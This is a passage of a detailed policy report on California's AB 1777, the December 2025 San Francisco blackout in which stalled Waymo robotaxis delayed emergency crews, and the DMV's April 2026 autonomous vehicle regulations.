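If a vehicle has an override system that lets a person on the scene move it, the manufacturer must give police and firefighters access to the system in an emergency so they can immobilize the vehicle or move it out of the way. The manufacturer must also train them to use the system and keep the training up to date. The Legislature named only these two groups in this provision, so an ambulance crew has no clear right to the same access.

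AB 1777 does not require a vehicle to have an override. Waymo's cars have one, according to the June 2026 committee analysis, but the purpose-built vehicles of Zoox, another robotaxi company, have no steering wheel to serve as one. A crew blocked by a vehicle without an override depends on the remote operator.

### A gas leak on one block

AB 1777 also lets officials keep a whole fleet away from an emergency by sending the manufacturer an "emergency geofencing message". A geofence is a virtual boundary around a real place.

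Once an official notifies a manufacturer that they want to start sending geofencing messages, the manufacturer has 30 business days, or about six weeks, to supply the necessary information. A city therefore needs to notify manufacturers weeks before an emergency. If a contractor breaks a gas main and the city has never done so, its dispatch center may not know where to send the message.

A dispatcher's message to a robotaxi company must identify the place to avoid, by address, intersection or coordinates, and give an initial duration based on a reasonable assessment of the emergency. For example, "Avoid the 400 block of Oak Street until 4:00 p.m. because of a gas leak" should be enough. The dispatcher can use any commonly available means of communication. If two companies run robotaxis in the city, the dispatcher has to contact both, because the Legislature did not set up a shared channel.

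The company receives the message immediately, so it has until 2:06 p.m. to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the block. The deadline applies only to giving that direction, so a car already on Oak Street may take several more minutes to drive out, or may get stuck. FOX 11 Los Angeles' *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'* (2026) said the company had to force the vehicle to detour or exit within two minutes, which is a much stricter requirement than the Legislature set.

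If a robotaxi stops in front of a fire engine and a firefighter asks for help through the car's voice device, AB 1777 requires a remote operator to respond within 30 seconds. If a dispatcher calls the company's telephone line instead, the company has 30 seconds to answer. The operator must be able to act on the firefighter's request, but AB 1777 sets no deadlines after the initial response, including for clearing the street. It also does not require the company to send anyone to the scene. SB 1246 adds a duty to dispatch a technician, starting in July 2028.

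Firefighters can move the car themselves if it has an override and they have been trained to use it. If the repair takes longer than expected, the dispatcher can extend the geofence beyond 4:00 p.m.

The gas leak qualifies because AB 1777 defines an emergency as a "sudden, unexpected occurrence" that requires immediate action to protect life, health, property or essential public services. A parade would not normally qualify. The April 2024 version of the bill would also have let officials send messages about construction zones and planned events, according to the Assembly Committee on Transportation's *AB 1777 (Ting)* (2024).

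### What happens to a company that does not comply

Under AB 1777, the DMV cannot renew or reinstate a manufacturer's permit, or approve a larger operational design domain, unless the manufacturer certifies that it fully complies with the requirements for the telephone line, the voice device and the override. The bill sets no fine for leaving a dispatcher on hold.

The committee's staff identified a weakness in this in April 2024. Testing permits expired every two years, but deployment permits did not expire. A company with a deployment permit would therefore have to certify its compliance only when it wanted to expand its territory, and one that never did could ignore the duties without making a false statement.

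The certification also doesn't cover geofencing, which is in a different subdivision. A manufacturer could take ten minutes to pass on a geofencing order about a gas leak and still truthfully make the certification AB 1777 requires. The DMV kept its general power to suspend permits for safety reasons.

The bill places fewer requirements on heavy trucks. Commercial vehicles rated at 10,001 pounds or more do not need the voice device, and their manufacturers do not have to provide override access or certify compliance. The manufacturers must still run the telephone line and obey geofencing messages. The exemption does not cover passenger transportation vehicles, so heavy robotaxis must meet the full requirements. When the bill passed, the DMV did not yet allow driverless trucks of this size on public roads, and the Legislature let the DMV write separate rules for how these trucks should interact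 with emergency crews.

### The notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance

Under section 38752, a peace officer who sees an AV apparently breaking the Vehicle Code or a local traffic ordinance can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The notice must identify the alleged violation, its date, time and place, and the car's license plate. The autonomous technology must be engaged at the time of the alleged violation, whether or not anyone is in the car.

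The officer issues the notice to the manufacturer, which must forward it to the DMV within 72 hours unless the department sets a different deadline. Ting told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the notice "goes directly to the DMV", but under the act the department relies on the company to report its own alleged violation. The DMV's regulations of April 2026 set out how officers deliver the notices and what happens if a company fails to forward one.

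Unlike a traffic ticket, the notice does not start a court case that can end in a fine and points on a driver's record. It also creates no presumption that the vehicle is unsafe, and the manufacturer can dispute what happened. Its practical value is that the DMV can use it when deciding whether to restrict or suspend a permit.

FOX 11 correctly reported that the law defined no specific punishment for repeated notices, but it also inaccurately described the notices as "mirroring the consequences faced by human drivers".

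The notice is also of limited use to fire crews. Most firefighters are not peace officers, so if a robotaxi drives over their hose, they need an officer who saw it happen to issue the notice. And if a robotaxi stalls in front of a fire station and delays an engine, an officer may not be able to easily name a traffic violation.

### How the ticket became a notice

Ting originally wanted police to ticket driverless cars. In April 2024, his office promised that the cars could be cited "just like a human behind the wheel" (Office of Assemblymember Phil Ting, 2024). San Francisco police had been unsure whether they could cite an AV for a moving violation and who should receive the citation. The bill resolved both questions by making the manufacturer responsible whenever the self-driving technology was engaged.

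The April version would also have let the DMV penalize a company without suspending it, by restricting where, when and how fast its cars drove. The California Legislature dropped that power from the 16 May version but kept the tickets.

| Proposal | 16 April 2024 | 16 May 2024 | Final act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic tickets issued to the manufacturer | Yes | Yes | No, replaced by notices |
| DMV restrictions on area, hours, road type, speed or weather | Yes | No | No |
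| Software errors fixed within 60 days of a conviction | Yes | Yes | No |
| Collision reports within five days | Yes | Yes | No |
| Quarterly counts of automatic stops on public roads | Yes | Yes | No |
| Independent check that cars respond to lights and sirens | Yes | No | No |

The Assembly passed the May version by 72 votes to 0. The bill kept the tickets until 23 August, eight days before the end of the session. Amendments that day replaced them with notices at the request of Newsom's administration, according to the Senate floor analysis in CalMatters' *AB 1777* (2024).

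One reason was an objection from the Judicial Council, which sets policy for the state courts. In a letter of 2 August, the council called the plan to use traffic courts "not operationally viable". It argued that traffic penalties were designed for individuals, and that the tools courts use to enforce unpaid fines, such as license suspensions and wage garnishment, do not clearly apply to manufacturers. It added that tickets might go unanswered while a faulty car kept driving. The council preferred an administrative process at the DMV. It withdrew its opposition on 28 August because the amendments had removed the matter from the courts (Jasperson, 2024, *Assembly Bill 1777 (Ting), as amended August 23, 2024*).

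The council had a point about licenses and wages, since a company has neither. But the letter also said bank levies might not work, and companies have bank accounts. Its argument is a better case for collecting the money differently than for having no fine.

Ting also gave up the tickets because, he told Mission Local, fines would just become a cost of doing business for billion-dollar companies. He wanted the DMV to learn what was going wrong on the streets. His objection to fines is reasonable, since an ordinary traffic fine would hardly affect Waymo. But a notice would affect the company even less unless the DMV acted on it.

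The Teamsters, a union representing commercial drivers, said the amendments took the bill "significantly backwards". Human drivers would still face fines or even criminal charges for driving on the wrong side of the road, while a company would get only a notice. Aaron Peskin, the president of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, was also disappointed but called the bill a step in the right direction because it would give the state information that companies were keeping to themselves.

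The bill's listed opponents changed sharply in August. On August 12 they included the Judicial Council, Tesla, the California Trucking Association and several developers of self-driving trucks. By August 29 these groups were no longer listed, and the new opponents included the Teamsters, the state labor federation, consumer groups and the California Professional Firefighters. Consumer Attorneys of California had switched from support to opposition. The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association opposed the bill throughout, while San Francisco and its fire department continued to support it.

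The emergency duties were much less controversial. Some first responders had wanted to move vehicles themselves without going through a remote operator. The Senate added the override access and training after its transportation committee's staff suggested giving first responders more direct control. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority supported the bill as a way to make encounters between the vehicles and emergency crews safer.

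The Senate passed the amended bill 23 to 9, and the Assembly agreed to the changes 41 to 1, according to Plural Policy's *AB 1777* (2024). In the final Assembly analysis, staff complained that the bill did not specify the consequences for a company that received a notice or failed to report one. They suggested that the DMV adopt smaller restrictions by regulation and consider asking the Legislature for authority to fine AV companies. The DMV adopted such restrictions in 2026.

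### Two rival bills

Cortese's Senate Bill 915 would have given cities much more power. As it stood in June 2024, the bill would have let cities of at least 250,000 people pass ordinances that limited the number of AVs, restricted their hours, capped fares and set fines for moving violations or obstructing traffic. Smaller cities next to them could have adopted similar ordinances, but no city could have banned the safe operation of AVs. Unlike AB 1777, the bill also required every vehicle in an AV service to have an override or similar system that first responders could use.

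The League of California Cities argued that robotaxis were operating without any input from local governments or emergency responders. It cited at least 85 incidents between January 2023 and February 2024 in which AVs interfered with San Francisco's firefighters or emergency responses. The California Labor Federation, a co-sponsor of the bill, made a similar argument.

The Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 915 (Cortese)* (2024) argued that congestion charges might work better than caps on vehicles, that apps already showed passengers the fare in advance, and that the state could handle safety inspections. It also warned that a city free to set fines of any size might write tickets to raise revenue. That objection was fair, but a maximum fine would have addressed it. SB 915 passed the Senate 26 to 9 and stalled in the Assembly committee.

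Newsom vetoed Assembly Bill 3061, by Matt Haney of San Francisco. It would have required manufacturers, from 31 July 2025, to report to the DMV every collision, traffic violation and disengagement involving their vehicles in California, as well as any assault or harassment of a passenger or safety driver. The DMV could have fined companies that failed to turn over the data.

AB 3061 did not require companies to count how often their cars stopped automatically in the road, although the Transportation Committee's staff thought this information would be highly valuable. AB 1777 originally required this count, but the Senate removed the bill's reporting provisions. After a year of legislation prompted largely by stalled robotaxis, California still had no statute requiring companies to report the stalls.

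### Why the duties started in July 2026

Companies doubted that they could meet the bill's requirements in time. According to the Senate analyses, for example, nobody had created a device to signal to emergency crews that a car's self-driving system was off, and no protocols existed for emergency geofencing. The Legislature delayed the duties until 1 July 2026, expecting the technology to be ready by then.

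The August amendments removed the signaling device, which earlier versions had required to work from at least 50 or 100 feet away, but kept the start date. Geofencing was then the better reason for the delay. It is harder to see why it should take 21 months to set up a telephone line answered within 30 seconds, which needs staff and fleet-tracking software.

The June version of the bill would have let officials send geofencing messages as soon as it took effect, which Senate staff treated as a drafting error. The final Senate analysis gives the start date as 1 January 2026, but under the act, every duty in section 38751 begins on 1 July 2026.

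The notices had no fixed start date because Section 38752 could not take effect until the DMV issued regulations, and the Legislature set no deadline for them. Senate staff feared that this could take several years. The DMV took about 19 months, and its *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) also took effect on 1 July 2026.

Until then, police could not use them. On 27 September 2025, a year after Newsom signed AB 1777, an officer in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, stopped a Waymo car that had allegedly made an illegal U-turn. A photograph in Piedmont Exedra's *Self-driving cars could receive notices of traffic violations under new law* shows the stop. Claycord (2026) reported that the department contacted the company because it could not issue a citation.

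## The San Francisco power outage of December 2025

On Saturday, 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025). That was nearly a third of the customers of the local utility, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E). Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo's driverless cars began to stall at intersections and in traffic lanes. One held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. Newsom had signed AB 1777 more than a year earlier, but the emergency duties it imposed would not start for another six months.

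### Why the cars stopped

Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it can safely go, and waits for an answer. Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a blog post published three days after the outage, that it had added these checks out of caution in its early days and that they had worked in smaller outages.

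Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But at about 5 p.m., requests for remote assistance rose far above usual, the assistants fell behind, and some cars sat at intersections waiting for a reply. The Assembly Transportation Committee later reported that Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars nationwide. This may be enough when cars need help at different times, but in a blackout many need the same help at once.

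Some of the assistants work in the Philippines, which annoyed San Francisco's supervisors. Waymo's Chinmay Jain told them the location "had no implications" for the outage. That is plausible, since a queue's length depends mostly on how many people are answering.

The backlog does not explain why a Waymo car was blocking traffic at the burning substation when firefighters found it at about 2:20 p.m., well before the requests piled up. Waymo (2026) told the CPUC that its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first hours. If so, the car at the substation must have stopped for some other reason.

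### Counting stops, not cars

Waymo's cars had 1,593 "stoppage events" in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The CPUC defines a stoppage event as a stop of two minutes or more in which the car cannot proceed without outside help, for instance from a remote assistant. Since 829 Waymo cars spent time in the area during those hours, the average was just under two stoppage events per car.

Several documents counted stops as vehicles. The Senate Judiciary Committee's April 2026 analysis of SB 1246 said the outage had stalled "thousands of Waymo robotaxis", which is impossible if only 829 were there. Senator Dave Cortese's press release *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles* gave a figure of about 1,500 vehicles, and the county transportation authority, SFCTA, made the same mistake.

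The count of 1,593 stops is a rough measure of how badly the cars blocked the streets. Waymo said it included some routine stops, such as waiting behind another vehicle or in heavy traffic. A two-minute wait also counts the same as a 40-minute blockage. Waymo claims confidentiality for the detailed data it reports to the CPUC, so San Francisco can't check how long each stop lasted or whether it was on an ambulance's route.

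More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. Those stops would not count as "immobilizations" under the reporting rules the DMV adopted in April 2026, which cover only cars that someone has to retrieve or drive.

### Thirty-one calls to Waymo

Between about 3 p.m. and 8 p.m., San Francisco's 911 dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. They spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold, according to the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The agency wrote that one person was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold, though later accounts usually say that the whole 53 minutes was hold time. Dispatchers were also handling about 40% more 911 calls than on an average day.

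Mayor Daniel Lurie bypassed the hotline and texted Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, at 5:46 p.m. to say that a car was blocking a fire truck on its way to a fire on Grant Avenue. He sent five messages in three hours, and the two also spoke by phone, according to *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), a San Francisco Chronicle report republished by Mass Transit. Lurie said afterwards that he had called to ask Waymo to "get the cars off the road immediately".

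Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. It is not clear whether Lurie played a part in the suspension, and the messages suggest that he did not hear about it right away. At 8:24 p.m., Mawakana wrote that all the locations were clear and that every car had pulled over or was returning to base.

Driverless cars were still on the streets after rides were suspended, and it was after the suspension, between 6 p.m. and 8 p.m., that the city received the most reports about them.

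The hotline had also failed on 8 June 2025, during another activation of the city's emergency operations center. Dispatchers made five calls totaling 38 minutes and got no effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after Lurie sent a text. A rare blackout therefore can't fully explain the long waits in December. Relying on a mayor's texts is also a poor backup for a hotline, particularly in a smaller city whose mayor may not have the chief executive's number.

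### Delays to fire engines and ambulances

The Fire Department's dispatch records identify three incidents in which Waymo cars got in the way that day:

- At the substation, the first crew to arrive found a Waymo car blocking traffic. Firefighters had to move it, instead of doing their assigned work, so that more units could get in.
- A disabled Waymo car stopped an ambulance that dispatchers had sent toward Natoma and 7th streets at 5:14 p.m. Staff called Waymo at 5:28 p.m. to have the car moved, and again at 5:55 p.m. to ask when its field team would arrive. The ambulance reached its destination 40 minutes late.
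- A Waymo car fully blocked Grant Avenue and held up a fire unit on its way to a working fire nearby. Dispatchers called Waymo at 5:43 p.m., and one of them was still on hold ten minutes later. Another unit had already reached the fire at 5:36 p.m., four minutes after the dispatch.

Only the ambulance has a recorded delay in minutes. The city did not say what happened to the patient.

These records show one late ambulance, one blocked fire unit and one crew that had to move a car. They do not show that Waymo slowed the Fire Department as a whole, which took 801 calls in 24 hours, compared with a daily average of 507. Supporters of stricter rules made claims that went beyond these records. Two days after the outage, Supervisor Bilal Mahmood said the stalled cars had severely affected the department's ability to reach fires quickly, as KALW's *SF Supervisor calls for hearing on Waymo stoppage*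 (2025) reported. SEIU California, the union that sponsored SB 1246, wrote that the cars had blocked "fire trucks and ambulances responding to emergencies".

The records probably miss some cases, because crews in a blackout have more urgent work than reporting problems with robotaxis. SFMTA searched more widely, using calls to 911 and the city's 311 line and reports from fire and transit staff. It found 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. About a fifth of the 42 mentioned emergency services. In seven, Waymo cars blocked public transit vehicles, one of which ran 41 minutes late. But the agency acknowledged that it was hard to separate the effects of the cars from those of the outage.

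### How Waymo recovered the cars

Waymo had started calling some cars back at about 3 p.m., because its own facilities were losing power. After suspending the service, it told the rest to park or return to their depots in waves.

A Waymo spokesperson told the public broadcaster KQED that the company's roadside teams and tow trucks had retrieved cars 62 times and that first responders had moved two more cars (*Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026). Some of the retrieved cars had parked out of the way of traffic. According to city records, first responders moved cars in at least four incidents, twice as many as Waymo knew about. The California Assembly Committee on Transportation wrote in its June 2026 background paper that the cars had ultimately completed their trips and returned to their depot, without mentioning those that people had to retrieve or move.

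At a hearing on 2 March 2026, Mary Ellen Carroll, head of the city's Department of Emergency Management, and other officials complained that first responders were becoming "default roadside assistance". Waymo's representatives apologized for the disruption and agreed that companies relied too much on first responders. Sam Cooper, manager of Waymo's incident response program, took "full responsibility for the communication gaps".

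By then Waymo had set up an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, so staff can react sooner. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, and cars there no longer need to ask a remote assistant before crossing a dark intersection. It had also given hotline staff more training and set up a system for dealing with the most urgent problems first.

These changes should help in the next power cut, but it is less clear how much they would help in an earthquake, when cars might request remote assistance for many reasons at once. Legal commentary published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that the cars could not have received remote assistance at all if the outage had taken down all wireless communications. San Francisco asked state regulators to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet, and exercises to test them. Waymo told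 the CPUC that the outage raised no safety or reliability issues that the agency's rulemaking needed to address, which is hard to accept given that an ambulance had arrived 40 minutes late.

Cooper could not tell the supervisors how many extra staff Waymo had hired for emergencies. Cooper also would not commit to connecting Waymo's software directly to the city's "avoid the area" messages, a step that both the Fire Department and Carroll's department had recommended.

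### What Assembly Bill 1777 would have changed

On the day of the outage, the DMV's 2018 rules still applied, and they set no time limit for answering first responders. AB 1777 would have helped most with the hotline. The long holds would have violated its 30-second limit, and that prospect, even without a fine, might have led Waymo to staff the line better. But when staff called about the ambulance for the second time, they wanted to know when a field team would arrive, and AB 1777 would not have let them insist on a time.

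The voice device in each car would have made less difference, because Waymo's cars already had an external speaker and microphone. According to SFMTA, when a car is in their way, firefighters first try hand signals, then talk to the company through the car. If the remote staff cannot move the car, the staff can release control so that a firefighter can drive it away. AB 1777 would have limited the wait to reach someone through the car to 30 seconds, but Waymo would still have needed enough staff to meet that limit.

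The same goes for the rules on moving a car by hand. Waymo already let first responders take control of its cars, and said it had trained more than 25,000 of them in the United States and abroad. The crew at the substation did move the car, but they complained about having to, and AB 1777 would not have changed that.

Geofencing might have helped on Grant Avenue. The city sent companies "avoid the area" messages at 5:32 p.m. and 5:37 p.m., but Waymo had no statutory deadline for acting on them. If AB 1777 had been in force and the first message had met its requirements, Waymo would have had until 5:34 p.m. to direct its fleet away from the fire. This could have kept the car off the street, but only if it had not yet arrived.

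Police could also have reported illegally stopped cars to the DMV through notices of noncompliance, but that would not have cleared the streets that evening.

On 4 July 2026, three days after AB 1777's duties took effect, Waymo cars added to gridlock around San Francisco's Independence Day celebration at the Golden Gate Bridge. Some ran out of battery and needed tow trucks, but other stalled robotaxis blocked the trucks, according to Mission Local's *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (2026). Answering the phone quickly does little to help when a car has no power and a tow truck can't reach it. On 16 July, Lurie wrote to state regulators to ask for tougher standards, citing both the holiday and the December outage.

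### Other incidents in 2025 and 2026

Supporters of SB 1246 also pointed to a grass fire near Redwood City, south of San Francisco, in August 2025. According to Cortese's press release, a driverless car became stranded near the fire, and a California Highway Patrol officer needed about 30 minutes to get into it and move it. TechCrunch's *Waymo relies on firefighters and police to bail out stuck robotaxis* reported that the car belonged to Waymo and that the company's remote staff had failed to get it out. A Waymo employee called 911 and wanted officers to drive the car away and arrange transportation for its passenger. TechCrunch identified at least six emergencies in which first responders had to take control of a Waymo car.

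On 1 March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. A police officer got in and drove the car out of the way, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). California's rules did not apply there, but the case is good evidence that the problem was not limited to blackouts or to San Francisco.

There is less evidence for some other claims. SEIU wrote that driverless cars had driven through active police standoffs and over fire hoses, but the passages legislative committees quoted from its letters give no dates, places or companies. Cruise cars had run over hoses in San Francisco by 2023, but the letters do not establish that this was still happening in 2025 or 2026.

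In July 2026, the San Francisco Fire Department said it had 31 internal reports about driverless cars. It did not say what period they covered, so they can't be compared with the nearly 60 incidents the city had counted by August 2023. Mariano Elias, a department spokesperson, said that Waymo cars detect the siren and stop, but in the fire engine's path, so the two end up "nose to nose". Supervisor Connie Chan was preparing a local law to charge companies when their cars impeded an emergency response. ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026) called this a fine, although Chan described it as a fee to recover the city's costs.

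Federal officials had become impatient too. On 8 July, the head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates vehicle safety, said companies must quickly address a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles (Claims Journal, *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says*, 2026). The agency gave them until the end of the month to present solutions (Popa, *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*, 2026). On 28 July, Representative Kevin Mullin proposed a federal bill that would require a 24-hour hotline for public officials and a process for geofencing emergencies, both of which California had required since the beginning of the month.

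## The DMV regulations of April 2026

On 28 April 2026, four months after the San Francisco outage, the DMV adopted its biggest revision of the autonomous vehicle rules since it first allowed driverless cars in 2018. The new regulations set out procedures for companies and police to follow in carrying out AB 1777. They also let the department punish a company without taking away its permit, but not impose fines.

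### From the first draft to the final text

The DMV began work on the regulations long before the outage. It published a draft on 30 August 2024, four weeks before Newsom signed AB 1777, and held a workshop on 14 October. It formally proposed the regulations, including AB 1777's requirements, on 25 April 2025, according to the California Assembly Committee on Transportation.

Written comments closed on 9 June 2025, and the DMV held a hearing in San Francisco the next day. The DMV listed manufacturers, privacy and consumer advocates, and local transportation agencies among the attendees, but no police or fire departments.

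The department then revised the text twice. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* gives the comment periods as 3 to 18 December 2025 and 21 January to 5 February 2026. The first period ended two days before the outage.

Some of the changes reduced companies' obligations to first responders. Commenters complained that the proposed geofencing rules went further than AB 1777, so in December the DMV rewrote its definitions of an emergency, a geofencing message and the area to avoid to match the statute. It had also proposed requiring that remote staff be able to let an official move the car. Commenters doubted that companies with purpose-built vehicles could comply, and the DMV limited this requirement to cars with an override system. It also dropped a plan to issue a permit to every remote assistant, because assistants do not drive the car and may change jobs often.

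The DMV attributed these changes to the comments and the wording of AB 1777, not to the outage. The department did not respond to the outage in the second revision, for example by setting minimum staffing levels for remote assistance, although it had a month to do so.

### A longer interaction plan

The DMV renamed the law enforcement interaction plan the "First Responder Interaction Plan" and expanded it. The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* now also requires:

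- pictures or diagrams of the car, and instructions for approaching it safely;
- instructions for using the two-way voice device;
- an explanation of how to tell whether anyone is inside, how to help them out and where crews can safely cut the body;
- any special advice on fighting a fire in or around the car;
- instructions for towing it and for coordinating with remote staff;
- the manufacturer's address, which police need for sending notices of noncompliance.

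The plan must let crews remove the car from the active part of the road, either on their own or with remote staff. A company still has to review its plan every year, and must now also update it in light of incidents involving first responders. At least ten business days before driverless testing begins, the company must give the plan's web address to every police, fire and ambulance agency in the area.

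The DMV also fixed several weaknesses in the 2018 rules. The deployment rules now refer to the correct subdivision for the interaction plan. Companies must continuously monitor the communication link, using a redundant network, in commercial service as well as in testing. For driverless testing, they must certify that their technology is designed to follow traffic law. They must also notify cities in writing before commercial service begins, but unlike the notice for testing, this notice does not have to include the number of cars. The omission is odd because San Francisco's complaints in 2023 were largely about how quickly the fleets would grow.

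The regulations repeat AB 1777's requirement that companies train police and firefighters to use an override system. Companies must also supply material about their self-driving systems to help agencies develop their own courses. The DMV did not set a minimum number of training sessions or require companies to reach every fire station.

Some of these rules could be challenged in court. The law firm Covington warned that requirements for equipment such as the voice device might intrude on vehicle design, which the federal government regulates. The Teamsters also promised to sue over the regulations, which opened the state's roads to heavy driverless trucks.

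### Who can work as remote staff

The DMV replaced the "remote operator" of the 2018 rules with two roles, the remote driver and the remote assistant, and set separate standards for each.

Remote drivers need a DMV permit. They must have held a valid license for the previous three years, with no more than one violation point and no at-fault crash that injured or killed someone. A conviction for driving under the influence in the previous ten years also disqualifies them. These are essentially the standards for a test driver who sits in the car.

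Remote assistants need a valid driver's license but no DMV permit. The company must train and certify them for each type of request they handle. The DMV told the Assembly committee that it accepts foreign licenses, so the staff can work abroad.

A company must also explain to the DMV how it decides how many assistants to have available. The regulations cover assistants' qualifications in detail but set no minimum number, although a shortage of assistants left Waymo's cars waiting in the December outage.

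The DMV also kept the ambiguous "or" in AB 1777's list of what remote staff must be able to do for an official, so a company could still argue that its staff do not need every ability on the list.

### Geofencing with a possible penalty

The regulations keep AB 1777's geofencing deadlines but do not add a standard message format or a shared channel for reaching every company.

The main change is to enforcement. AB 1777 had left geofencing out of the certification that companies must give the DMV, but the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* includes it. A company with a deployment permit still makes this certification only when it applies to change its service, such as by adding a new area or car model. However, failing to comply with the deployment rules is also a ground for restricting, suspending or revoking a permit, so the DMV can now act against a company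 that never expands.

The California DMV warned in a press release, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), that it could restrict or suspend a company's permit if the company's cars violate a geofence. It also said that any car already inside the area must leave and no others may enter. The regulations themselves are less strict because, like AB 1777, they do not set a deadline for the cars to leave.

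### How police issue a notice of noncompliance

Police could begin issuing notices of noncompliance on 1 July 2026, according to the deployment rules and Covington. The Assembly committee's June 2026 paper gives the start date as 1 January 2026, which can't be right because the DMV had not yet adopted the procedure. *Driverless cars can now get citations* (Rodriguez, 2026) reported on 30 April that police would be able to cite companies for moving violations, but despite the "now" in the headline, they could not do so until July.

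At a traffic stop, the officer gives their name and department, then leaves the notice where the car's registration and insurance papers are kept. If someone from the company comes to the scene, the officer can hand it to them instead. An officer who sees a violation but does not stop the car must send the notice to the manufacturer and the DMV within 72 hours of the incident.

The manufacturer must forward a notice to the DMV electronically within 72 hours of receiving it. If the car's driving seemed to endanger others, an officer can mark the notice for priority review, which shortens the deadline to 24 hours.

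The rules do not specify when a manufacturer has "received" a notice that an officer leaves in the vehicle. Suppose an officer stops a robotaxi for driving around a police barrier on a Friday night and leaves a notice marked as a priority in the glove compartment. The company might treat the notice as received when the officer left it there, or when an employee found it at the depot on Saturday. A clear rule matters most for urgent cases like this and would have been easy to write.

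The Assembly committee's staff also pointed out that police do not have to send the DMV a copy of the notice. This is true of notices issued at traffic stops, but not of those issued without stopping the car. A company that fails to forward a notice from a traffic stop breaks the deployment rules and risks its permit, but the DMV may never find out unless the officer follows up.

### What the DMV can ask for next

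Once the DMV has a notice, it can demand sensor data, camera footage, and audio and video of the officer's encounter with the car. It can also send the company a "preliminary information notice", asking what happened and what the company has done to prevent a repeat. The DMV can ask the company to identify every incident of the same type, so an officer's report about one car could reveal a problem across the fleet. A company that does not answer these requests could lose its permit.

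The DMV can also start an inquiry after a credible report from a local agency or a member of the public, or after seeing a video online. Its power to request information expressly covers "emergency response interactions". A fire chief could therefore report a blocked engine directly to the department, which could then require the company to explain. This may be more useful to fire crews than the notice of noncompliance.

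### Immobilization reports

In 2024 the Legislature removed from AB 1777 a requirement that companies count their cars' automatic stops. The DMV brought back a narrower version by regulation. Companies must now report every "vehicle immobilization", in which a driverless car stops in an active travel lane, can't continue, and needs someone to retrieve it or drive it in person or remotely.

For each immobilization, a robotaxi company has to report:

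- the date and time, the car's coordinates and its vehicle identification number;
- the speed limit on that road;
- how many minutes the car stood there before a person at the scene or a remote driver drove it;
- what kinds of efforts were made to move it before a person took over the driving;
- whether it was blocking an active emergency vehicle or a first responder;
- whether it was interfering with the scene of an active emergency;
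- whether it had stopped on rail tracks;
- whether several of the company's cars were immobilized at the same time.

Companies with deployment permits file these reports every quarter, even if they had no immobilizations. The first full quarter after the DMV adopted the rules was July to September 2026.

The two questions about emergencies should produce better evidence than Cruise's keyword search of its own records did in 2023. Companies must also report their mileage every quarter, so the DMV can calculate how often cars get stuck per mile driven, which San Francisco could not do with its own log. The DMV can then see whether a rise in blocked streets comes from worse performance or from more driving.

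But the definition leaves out many of the stops that worried the city. A car that sits at a fire scene for half an hour until a remote assistant gives it a new route does not count as immobilized, because the software drove it away. A better rule would have required companies to report any stop that blocked an emergency crew, however it ended.

The reports also rely on the companies' own accounts. A company may not know that a fire engine had to turn around two blocks away, and the deployment rules do not require it to check with the fire department. The rules do not require the DMV to publish the reports either, so a city might not be able to compare them with its own dispatch records.

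### Penalties short of suspension

The new rules let the DMV order a company to shrink its fleet, whereas in August 2023 it had to ask Cruise to do so. Among other restrictions, the DMV can reduce the number of cars allowed in an area each day, limit the hours of service, or exclude certain places, types of road or weather. It can also require a test driver or support worker to be in the car, which in effect ends driverless service but lets the company keep operating.

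The DMV normally has to give 30 days' written notice before it restricts a deployment permit. If the company asks for a hearing within ten days of receiving the order, the restriction can't begin until the department has held the hearing and made a decision.

The DMV can impose a restriction immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard", meaning a substantial likelihood that someone will suffer a severe injury, or that a severe injury will get worse, before the department can finish investigating. The company has five days to request a hearing, and the DMV must hold it within 21 days of the request. The restriction stays in force in the meantime.

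Under these rules, the DMV could have ordered the fleet cut that Cruise accepted voluntarily in 2023, and could also have kept Cruise's cars out of downtown at rush hour. Cruise would have known how to get the limits lifted, because the DMV must remove a restriction once it is satisfied that the company has fixed the problem.

Cruise agreed to the voluntary cut on 18 August. To order a restriction that took effect the same day, the DMV would have had to find an imminent hazard. Otherwise it would have had to give 30 days' notice, and the restriction could not have begun until 17 September. Cars that repeatedly block ambulances might well qualify as an imminent hazard, because a patient's injuries can get worse during the delay. It would be harder to make that case after a single blocked fire engine.

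The new powers therefore solve most of the problem the DMV had with Cruise, but the DMV still uses them to respond to a company's overall conduct and can't fine a company a set amount for each ambulance it delays.

### The freeway bar of November 2026

On 11 November 2026, the DMV used its power to restrict permits and barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. It announced the decision six days later.

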